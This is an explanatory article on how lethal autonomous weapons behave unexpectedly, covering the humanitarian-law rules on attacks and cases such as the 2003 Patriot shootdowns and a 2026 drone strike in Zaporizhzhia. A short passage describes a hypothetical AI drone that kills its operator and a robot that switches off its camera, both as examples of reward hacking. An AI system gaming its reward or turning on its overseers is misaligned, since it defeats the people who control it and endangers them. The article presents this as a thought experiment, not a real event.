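# Precautions and procedures when lethal autonomous weapons behave unexpectedly

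## Autonomous weapons, unexpected behaviour and the rules on attacks

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have used such weapons for years, typically to shoot down missiles approaching a ship, vehicle or base. Sometimes these weapons behave in ways their users did not foresee. They may strike the wrong object, keep attacking when they should have stopped, or fail to respond to their operators. Precautions include tests and limits on the mission long before an attack, devices and people that can stop the weapon, and steps to take after a mistaken strike. International humanitarian law (IHL, also called the law of armed conflict) governs conduct in armed conflict and requires some of these precautions.

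Two influential texts define the weapons in nearly these words. One is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on them. The other is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first issued in October 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting humanitarian law. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the standard view and finds it among many states, campaigners and scholars. Britain's defence ministry, however, used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", a requirement so demanding that Britain could say it had no fully autonomous weapons. The government experts who meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in 2026 on a definition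 for lethal systems only. Yet people still cannot agree on what the term means, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The American wording may also change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's current title for the defence secretary, 90 days from June 2026 to issue an update of the directive.

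The standard definition does not mention artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since a mine goes off in response to whoever or whatever triggers its sensor. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine says that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", while an official insisted that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Because that assurance is only about AI, it does not cover a ship's automatic gun, which meets the Pentagon's own definition of an autonomous weapon with or without AI.

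A ship's defensive gun is the simplest case. It fires by itself at missiles about to hit the ship, because the crew may have no time to aim, while an operator watches and can stop the engagement. A missile-defence battery protects a larger area in a similar way, using interceptor missiles instead of shells. The Department of Defense exempts supervised defences of this kind from its special senior review when they protect crewed platforms or installations from incoming objects that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles an area searching for a target and destroys itself in the attack. The ICRC gives the example of loitering weapons used against enemy radars as part of a larger air attack. The broadest case is a drone that searches for a class of object, such as every truck of a certain shape in a district.

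Under the US Department of Defense directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks and the weapon attacks only those tanks. A weapon that attacks any tank of a given model, wherever it finds one, is autonomous, because choosing a general class does not count as choosing a target. The definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes drones that only steer themselves or home in on an object a person has already chosen, and software that recommends targets to a human.

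### From activation to strike

Before anyone activates the weapon, its makers or users give it a target profile, a generalised description of what it is to attack, such as the shape, heat signature, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. After activation, sensors measure features of the surroundings such as heat, light, movement, sound and radio emissions. Software or a simpler mechanism classifies the readings by comparing them with the profile. If they match closely enough, the match itself triggers the strike.

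The ICRC names four things that must go right in this chain: the profile must describe only things that the attacker may lawfully attack; the sensor must detect the features in the profile; the software or fuse must respond to them correctly; and the shot must hit the object that triggered it. If any one of these fails, the weapon can kill the wrong people. A match is also based on much less information than a soldier's recognition of an enemy. The same paper points out that, in sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it.

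Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition at noon to search a valley for three hours, with a target profile that fits a type of air-defence radar. At launch the commander knows the profile, the boundaries and the time limit, but not which radar will switch on, when it will do so, or who will be next to it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) explains that the user decides on force further in advance than with older weapons, based on assumptions about later circumstances. Armed forces accept this because the weapon can then react faster than a person and work where the enemy has cut communications. The user's ignorance therefore results from the same advance decision that makes the weapon attractive, and is not a defect for engineers to remove.

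Users can predict the behaviour of some autonomous weapons far better than others. A ship's gun that operates for a few minutes on the open sea, against objects flying at the ship at missile speed, is unlikely to surprise its users. Surprises become more likely as the area grows, the mission lengthens and more civilians are nearby. Most current use is near the safer end of this range. According to the ICRC, armed forces use most of these weapons where civilians are absent or fenced out, many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human supervises almost all of them in real time. In the same paper, the ICRC describes armed forces moving away from those limits, towards more kinds of target, more kinds of situation and swarms.

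### Where unexpected behaviour comes from

Unexpected behaviour is any action or failure to act that the commander and operator did not foresee. A malfunction is unexpected behaviour that results from hardware or software not working as designed. An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense also uses this last term for unacceptable harm to bystanders. Unexpected behaviour need not involve an attack, as when a drone fails to return to base. An unintended engagement can also be foreseen, as when a commander launches a weapon knowing that it may hit a bus, and it does. How the law treats such a known risk is a separate question.

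Unexpected behaviour has five main sources. The examples are invented.

- A part breaks: a cracked heat sensor registers a hot engine where there is only warm rock.
- The software contains an error: because of a coding mistake, the weapon goes on searching after its time limit has run out.
- The environment differs from the tests: an image-recognition program that passed its trials on dry roads classifies a snow-covered tractor as an armoured vehicle.
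- The enemy interferes: false satellite-navigation signals ("spoofing") shift a drone's search area onto a village.
- A human misunderstands the machine: the operator believes that the weapon will wait for approval, while it is in automatic mode.

All five appear in the US Department of Defense directive, which calls them all "failures". It lists causes including, but not limited to, human error, poor interaction between human and machine, malfunctions, coding errors, loss of communications, cyberattacks, tampering in the industrial supply chain, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Strictly speaking, only broken parts and coding errors are malfunctions, although an enemy can also cause a malfunction by hacking into the weapon and rewriting its software. A weapon deceived by a convincing decoy has not malfunctioned. The distinction matters in practice because mechanics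 and programmers can fix malfunctions, whereas the other failures require knowledge of the place, the opponent and the operators.

War makes unexpected behaviour more likely than peacetime experience would suggest, because hacking, deception and chance interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, are less common in civilian life. The ICRC therefore calls the operation of autonomous weapons in armed conflict "inherently less reliable". A weapon that keeps learning after activation can start to behave in ways its users never saw in trials, and a complex swarm can show patterns that no single member has. The ICRC concludes that both kinds of weapon would likely be unlawful in themselves. Lundgren and Wood, who do not campaign for or against autonomous weapons, reach a similar conclusion about weapons that learn in the field, because almost no test could certify a machine that may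 change afterwards.

A weapon can work exactly as designed and still do something nobody intended. For example, enemy soldiers may drive ordinary utility trucks, and a weapon may be set to attack vehicles with that shape. The ICRC warns of a high risk that similar trucks full of fleeing civilians would trigger it. The weapon could then kill civilians even though its sensor worked, its software classified the shape correctly and its strike was accurate. An inspection of the wreck would find no fault. The problem is that a truck's shape cannot establish whether soldiers are using it now. Even a truck that carried soldiers in the morning may be a civilian vehicle again by the afternoon.

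The opposite confusion concerns weapons that really are broken. Autonomous weapons are usually defined as weapons that "can" select and engage targets. Lundgren and Wood point out that, read strictly, this excludes a weapon whose target selection has failed, so the rules for autonomous weapons would stop applying to it just when they were needed. They propose adding the words "if properly functioning", so that the definition depends on what the machine does when it works. They admit that this may seem a small quibble, and it is hard to imagine a government seriously making this argument, but the three added words make clear that a broken weapon still counts as autonomous.

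### The rules on attacks

In 2019 the states party to the CCW affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. The most relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They govern "attacks", which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Shooting down a missile with a ship's gun is therefore an attack, as is a strike by a drone that searches for targets. States and lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, since that is the last moment when a person can make the assessments the law requires before a strike. On this view, the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period of its use, would be lawful. If the attack instead begins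 when the weapon selects a target, the user's obligations at launch are very different.

The rule of distinction requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Parties also may not attack soldiers who are surrendering or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that qualifies only through its use, such as a hotel that houses troops, may stop being a military objective within hours, while a tank or a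 warship, which qualifies by its nature, probably will not. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks, meaning those that the attacker does not or cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. According to the ICRC, activating an autonomous weapon without knowing what else in the area might trigger it is an indiscriminate attack.

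The proportionality rule bans an attack on a lawful target if it may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the test is what a person could reasonably foresee before the attack, including indirect harm such as the loss of a hospital's power supply. Both also depend on where and when the strike happens, and the user of an autonomous weapon may know neither. Several states add that the advantage should be assessed for the attack as a whole, not for isolated parts of it. For a weapon that strikes many times, this raises the question of which strikes can be assessed together. The ICRC would allow this for strikes on the radars of one air-defence system, but not for strikes on unrelated targets that happen to share a launch.

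Article 57 requires precautions in attack, which help an attacker follow the other two rules in practice but also go further. The attacker must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives and to assess whether the expected harm would be excessive, and they must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, when circumstances allow, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A proportionate attack can still breach Article 57 if the attacker failed to take a feasible step that would have spared civilians.

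Much therefore depends on the word "feasible", which means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. This wording comes from CCW protocols on mines and incendiary weapons. Staff planning a strike over three days can feasibly check far more than a crew with seconds before a missile arrives. Decisions are judged on the information reasonably available when they were made. It is harder to say whether choosing an autonomous weapon can itself make a precaution unfeasible. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, its user could argue that intervention was not feasible. The ICRC rejects this argument. It holds that if another weapon would have left time to intervene and so reduced the harm to civilians, the law may require the attacker to use that one. This is the ICRC's interpretation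 and is not explicit in the treaty, but without some such limit an attacker could avoid the duty to take precautions by choosing faster weapons.

These duties fall on people, since machines have no obligations under the law. Article 57 addresses several of them expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which covers planners and commanders. The ICRC extends the duty to judge an attack's lawfulness to those who execute it, and so to operators. States and armed groups must respect the rules as parties to the conflict, and they do so through the people who act for them. According to Boulanin and colleagues, states have yet to settle how the duties divide when one person writes the target profile, another approves the mission and a third activates the weapon. They also describe a more basic disagreement. Some read humanitarian law as a set of limits on effects, so that any mix of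 humans and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. Others think the law also requires humans to make certain judgements themselves.

Additional Protocol I binds the states that have joined it. Customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law, also binds those that have not. The ICRC matches the Protocol's provisions on distinction, proportionality and precautions with customary rules from its own study of state practice, so states outside the treaty are still bound by the core of these rules. Legal review under Article 36 checks whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC describes this review as an obligation for the Protocol's parties, but only as important for other states.

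## How autonomous weapons have gone wrong in use

The best-documented accidents with a highly automated weapon happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within two weeks, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. It is an autonomous weapon only in automatic mode, when it fires unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the engagement.

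*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built in the early 1970s to defend against nuclear missiles. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work on Patriot goes back more than 35 years. Safeguard's computer was meant to take over in a nuclear war, when its users would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where its radar picks up far more objects that are hard to classify, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the missiles left too little time for manual control. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army came out of the war very confident in the system.

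### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot battery was protecting ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its rules of engagement also let the crew fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification-friend-or-foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the interceptor killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

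The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out eight contributory factors found by the RAF's board of inquiry, some of which concerned the weapon's settings. The criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also faulted the rules of engagement, which did not stop a crew from treating a friendly aircraft as a missile and firing in self-defence.

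The crew's training and equipment were also factors. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, possibly because of the poor communications.

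The aircraft's encrypted IFF was also not working, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen could not follow the procedure for flying with a failed IFF without knowing about the failure, and the board also found the instructions misleading. The people who planned the return routes had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

The only malfunction the board found was in the Tornado. Patriot's computer applied its criteria as programmed. The board listed "autonomous" operation among the factors, but it meant that the battery was working without proper links to its headquarters. It is not entirely clear which firing mode the crew was using. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests a human decision, while Hawley implies that batteries were routinely in automatic mode. The difference may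 have been small in practice. Hawley argues that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and this crew acted on the computer's classification.

The American investigation emphasized the aircraft's role more than the British one did. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, a US military news report (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the causes.

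### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders responded by letting batteries stay in automatic mode but putting their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, they wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to radar interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to find its target on the final approach. With no missile to find, it homed in on an F/A-18 returning to the carrier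 USS Kitty Hawk. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was alone in the aircraft and died.

An operator can abort a Patriot interceptor in flight, and an Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley calls this hindsight. He doubts the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18, and thinks they did what their training and commanders had encouraged them to do.

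The public summary of the military investigation gives a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it concluded that one battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and that a second battery, closer to the front, then made the same mistake. The two reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The article does not mention standby launchers or a misunderstood order. It quotes a spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted, but a board could still have recommended a reprimand that superiors rejected.

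These accounts imply different fixes. If the radar misread a real aircraft, the Army needed better classification criteria. If the track was a ghost and the launch resulted from a misunderstanding, it needed a clearer display of the firing mode and a command for "get ready" that could not start an attack. Hawley's account better explains how a launch could happen when nobody intended one, and he led the Army's later work on operator vigilance. But he published it fourteen years after the event, in what he calls a mostly personal story.

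After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war. The restriction stopped the accidents, but it would also have left the batteries almost useless against ballistic missiles if Iraq had fired any more, because there is often too little time to ask permission.

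The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and destroyed at least eight. Coalition aircraft meanwhile flew about 41,000 sorties near as many as 60 Patriot units, and Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft. That is one shootdown for roughly every 20,000 friendly flights, but also two of the system's eleven engagements. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, misclassifying even a tiny fraction of those flights is enough to make a large share of engagements mistaken.

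The Defense Science Board therefore criticised the largely automatic protocol, and the training that taught operators to trust the software, as suited to a heavy missile attack but not to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control and repairing the encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on automatic mode. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened.

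### Automatic guns

Phalanx, a ship's gun with its own radar, has been involved in two well-known accidents. In February 1991, a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that the battleship USS Missouri had released to mislead an incoming missile. A few rounds hit the Missouri. During a naval exercise in 1996, a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. The crew ejected and survived. Because a cable connected the aircraft to the target, a mistake about which object to shoot, or when to open fire, was enough to hit the A-6.

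The worst accident happened on land in October 2007, when an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla. Some early commentary blamed the gun's computer, while the military blamed a mechanical failure. If a mechanical part failed while the gun was under manual control, the accident is weak evidence about autonomous targeting, although writers on the subject often treat it as strong evidence. It would still show how quickly a powered gun can kill people nearby once it starts firing in the wrong direction.

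### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

The weapons described above were all used for defence, but the Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had apparently been sent to look for a target. The drone, a cheap fixed-wing Molniya, flew in a group of about six towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. None of them was transmitting radio signals. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, the drone missed its target, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

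The drone had no radio link to its operators, so they could neither watch its approach nor call it off. Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic teams carried out the only investigation made public so far, and the New York Times based its account on their findings. Their physical evidence is fairly strong on some points. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orins, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product.

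Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route, so this hardware doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target. The case for autonomy depends on the data stored in the computer. Ukrainian officials say this data was unencrypted and included terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Propane tanks were among them, and investigators think the tanks at the petrol station were the likely target.

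That last step is an inference, because code shows only what a drone was able to do. To establish what it did on a particular flight, investigators would need a log or images from its final seconds, and the published accounts mention neither. The reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computers inside, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article. The analysis of the software comes from Ukraine, a party to the war. Kateryna Bondar, a drone analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she made this conditional on the findings being confirmed, but other outlets left that condition out.

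Even if the findings are right, it is debatable how much the drone decided. Hindustan Times writes that operators sent it to an area without designating a target, which would clearly make it an autonomous weapon. Meduza describes operators programming a flight to a specific target, such as a petrol station, where the drone then picks out an object to hit. In that case, one could argue that people chose the target and the software chose only the aim point, as with the tank formation in the US Department of Defense directive. The stronger argument is probably that the software chose the target, because a petrol station contains many different objects, as well as people, and nobody had chosen among them. The evidence does not show exactly what instructions the operators gave.

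The reporting does not establish that the drone malfunctioned. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear the apartment building on its approach, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that it failed to manoeuvre around the building. Neither explains why. A part may have broken, or the software may have contained an error. The designers may also never have given a cheap experimental drone any way to avoid buildings, in which case it worked as designed. Defenders have hung plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks in the city to confuse image recognition, but no one has reported that this affected the drone on 6 July.

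The miss only partly explains the deaths. Local authorities told reporters that the drones had been attacking petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military objects. If this drone had hit a propane tank, it might have killed people at the petrol station instead. The strike on the wall was probably an unintended engagement, since nobody seems to have wanted to hit it, but it happened during an attack that people deliberately launched on a place with civilians in it.

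Russia had experimented with such weapons before Zaporizhzhia. In April 2026, Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* had already described another Russian drone, the V2U, as a move towards full autonomy. She relied partly on its behaviour in battle, such as flying where jamming blocks radio links, apparently choosing its own targets, and coordinating with other drones through visual markings. Behaviour is weaker evidence than code, because it can be hard to tell from the ground whether a drone picked its target or had it programmed before launch. The Molniya case is better documented, mainly because the computer was unencrypted.

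### Two stories that prove less than people claim

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used drones, and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating fighters. It said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 was in autonomous mode during an attack or identify anyone killed by one, although news stories soon announced that a drone had hunted down and killed people by itself. The panel also described no malfunction, so the incident would not be a case of unexpected behaviour even if the drone had chosen its own targets.

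The second story comes from a US Air Force colonel's remarks, which spread widely online in 2023 and reportedly described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator. The Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place. Its spokesperson called it "a hypothetical thought experiment", as quoted in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023).

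The thought experiment describes what AI researchers call reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its assigned measure in a way its designers did not want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. The thought experiment shows only that such a danger is conceivable. It is not an accident, and it provides no information about how often a real weapon might behave this way.

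### Why small errors become shootdowns

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, offers an explanation that fits many of these accidents. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system there is no slack, so a change in one part immediately changes another. When a system is both, small errors can combine before anyone has worked out what is happening.

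In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, interference produced a false track, which led to an order to get ready, and that order caused a launcher in automatic mode to fire. Each step was fairly ordinary, but nothing between them forced anyone to stop and check. The officer who gave the order could not see, or did not remember, that it would make the launcher fire.

UNIDIR also warns that redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra checks added for safety, can itself cause accidents, because each addition creates new interactions and may encourage people to take more risks. Putting Patriot's launchers on standby was such an addition. Commanders needed to do something after the Tornado was shot down, but they left the automatic mode on, so taking the launchers off standby also started the attack.

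UNIDIR also discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence. The word "bias" is a little misleading for the crew that shot down the Tornado, because the Army had trained them to trust the computer. With about a minute to decide and no view of the wider airspace, they also had little contrary evidence to consider. For these reasons, UNIDIR doubts that a human supervisor is enough to prevent accidents. People who oversee a machine may understand too little of what it is doing to correct it in time.

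Military advantage can also conflict with safety. UNIDIR gives the example of a commander who values radio silence more than an operator's ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down. The Zaporizhzhia drone is a similar case. It has no radio link that the enemy could jam or use to find the operator, but this also means the operator cannot stop it.

UNIDIR sets Perrow's pessimism against a more hopeful school, which holds that careful organisations, such as aircraft-carrier crews and air traffic controllers, can run dangerous technology very safely. The Patriot cases partly support both views. The exact chains of events would have been very hard to predict, but the Army had known for years that the IFF performed badly and that automatic mode handled ambiguous objects poorly. After 1991 it had also reduced its crews' experience and training. Given so many neglected warnings, "inevitable" is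 too strong a word for these accidents. UNIDIR's general argument rests heavily on nuclear reactors, space shuttles and aircraft autopilots, since there were few autonomous weapons to study in 2016.

Weapons that run the same software can all make the same error under the same conditions, whereas soldiers differ, so one soldier's mistake does not mean that the next will repeat it. If a program mistakes a snow-covered tractor for an armoured vehicle, every drone that runs it may do so on the first day of snow. An enemy who discovers the error can exploit it against all of those drones at once.

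The F/A-18 case also shows how copies of the same system can mislead their users. According to the Washington Post, the operators became more confident because two batteries reported the same missile. That would have been good evidence if the batteries' errors were independent, but both used the same kind of radar and software, so whatever fooled one could easily fool the other. No public inquiry has described a whole fleet of autonomous weapons attacking the wrong things at once. When weapons share identical software, a single correction can repair every copy, but until someone finds the error, using more copies leads to more mistaken attacks.

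### A small and lopsided record

A handful of cases over 35 years is a poor basis for estimating how often autonomous weapons fail. The public seldom hears about near misses, and armed forces rarely publish how many times a weapon worked properly. The Patriot missile system's use in 2003 is unusual because the numbers of engagements and friendly flights are known. For most other weapons, nobody outside the armed forces can calculate even a rough accident rate.

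The known cases are also not typical. Most involve soldiers or aircraft on the same side as the weapon, or an ally's. After the Tornado's loss, British investigators had the wreckage, the flight recorder, and cooperative American witnesses. Investigators of civilian deaths in an enemy strike can't expect such evidence or cooperation. Those deaths will usually be attributed to an autonomous weapon only if someone recovers its computer and can read it. If the Zaporizhzhia drone's software had been encrypted, the drone might have been mistaken for one flying a fixed route.

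The public record is incomplete even for the best-studied accidents. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and according to its public summary, there was often too little data to determine exact causes. US Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, and the Washington Post noted that the published summary did not explain how operators had confused a plane with a faster missile. UNIDIR lists faulty reporting and denial of responsibility among the things that stop organisations from learning from accidents. Public records also contain simple errors, such as the description of the Army's Patriot as a US Navy system in *Incident 445*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the F/A-18.

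The evidence about failures is therefore strongest for air defences that protect a fixed place under human supervision, and weakest for drones that search for targets out of their operators' reach.

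## Weighing the risk of malfunction before an attack

Humanitarian law has no separate rule about malfunctions, so a commander activating an autonomous weapon has to apply the ordinary rules on attacks to everything the weapon might do, including by mistake. The ICRC holds that users must understand a weapon's risk of error or malfunction in the conditions of the mission, as well as its likely reaction to tampering and deception. It compares this to a commander's need to know whether a guided bomb steers by satellite or by laser, because false signals can mislead satellite guidance and smoke can defeat laser guidance.

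Commanders may rely on the information reasonably available to them. But according to the ICRC, they must do everything feasible to get the information they need to assess the foreseeable consequences of an attack, and must keep that information up to date until launch.

The person who launches the weapon may know much less about it than the people who tested it. During the negotiations on Additional Protocol I, Switzerland complained that the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" could burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, recounts that most delegations still wanted a single rule for all situations, including close combat. According to the 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the high command must therefore instruct its subordinates properly. For autonomous weapons, this suggests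 that someone senior must have turned the test reports into instructions that a lieutenant can follow, such as a ban on launching in fog, but the lieutenant does not have to read the reports.

An invented battle shows what these duties involve. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems) (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes a war between two fictional states, Alpha and Beta. In one scenario, Alpha wants to destroy a Beta supply convoy at a canal bridge in poor light. The convoy consists of two armoured vehicles, two military trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles is carrying munitions or air-defence parts, but Alpha does not know which one. Civilians are driving on the same road. Cloud will make Alpha's sensors less reliable within the hour, and if Alpha waits, the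 convoy may disperse into a more populated area.

Alpha could use an autonomous weapon against the escorts and military trucks, or against the vehicle with the special cargo. Persi Paoli and colleagues list questions that a commander should answer, but leave all legal conclusions to their readers.

### Constant care

Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, a broader term than attacks. Jensen explains that military operations include any movement or other activity of the armed forces with a view to combat, so the duty covers failures even when the weapon doesn't attack anything. He cites the legal scholars Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who argue that an autonomous aircraft should not crash into civilian property when it loses contact with its operator.

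Alpha's commander would therefore need to know what a loitering munition does if it loses its link, finds no target or has to search through thickening cloud. Persi Paoli and colleagues put very similar questions to commanders. If the munition dives to the ground wherever it is when its battery runs low, the commander can plan a route over fields. If nobody knows what it does, the commander should find out or keep the munition away from villages.

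One check before the operation is not enough, because a failure rate may no longer be right after a software update or a change in the weather. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations that Jensen helped to write, interprets "constant" to mean that the duty of constant care continues throughout an operation and applies to everyone involved. Still, this is the vaguest duty in Article 57. It sets no acceptable failure rate, and its main use is probably to cover hazards that the more specific duties miss.

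### Verifying the target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective and does not have special protection, as a medical unit does. To do this, a commander needs to know how often the weapon attacks the wrong objects in conditions similar to those of the planned attack, and what those objects are. The weapon's general accuracy is not enough, because a program that recognises 98% of tanks in daylight might do much worse with trucks at dusk.

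In the convoy scenario, an error rate from trials might be reasonably accurate for a mission against the armoured escorts, because few civilians drive anything like an armoured vehicle. The other mission is against the vehicle with the special cargo, which may look like any other commercial vehicle. If five civilian trucks of the same model are also on the road, a weapon that cannot tell the six apart will choose a wrong one five times out of six, even when every part of it works. A better camera would not help if the trucks look identical from outside. Alpha's orders also allow attacks only on positively identified military objectives, which seems to rule out attacking the cargo vehicle unless better intelligence arrives.

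The ICRC points out that, in case of doubt, Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not a military objective. Whether an autonomous weapon strikes in such cases depends on its threshold for accepting a match with the target profile. A commander who does not know how strict that threshold is cannot tell whether the weapon will hold fire when there is doubt. In the ICRC's view, a commander who does not know what could trigger a strike is not permitted to launch the weapon.

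### Must a person verify each target?

Some campaigners argue that any use of autonomous weapons is unlawful because a machine replaces a person. Germany and Greece took a more moderate position at CCW meetings in 2019. According to Jensen, both supported the view that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets, although how much remains unclear.

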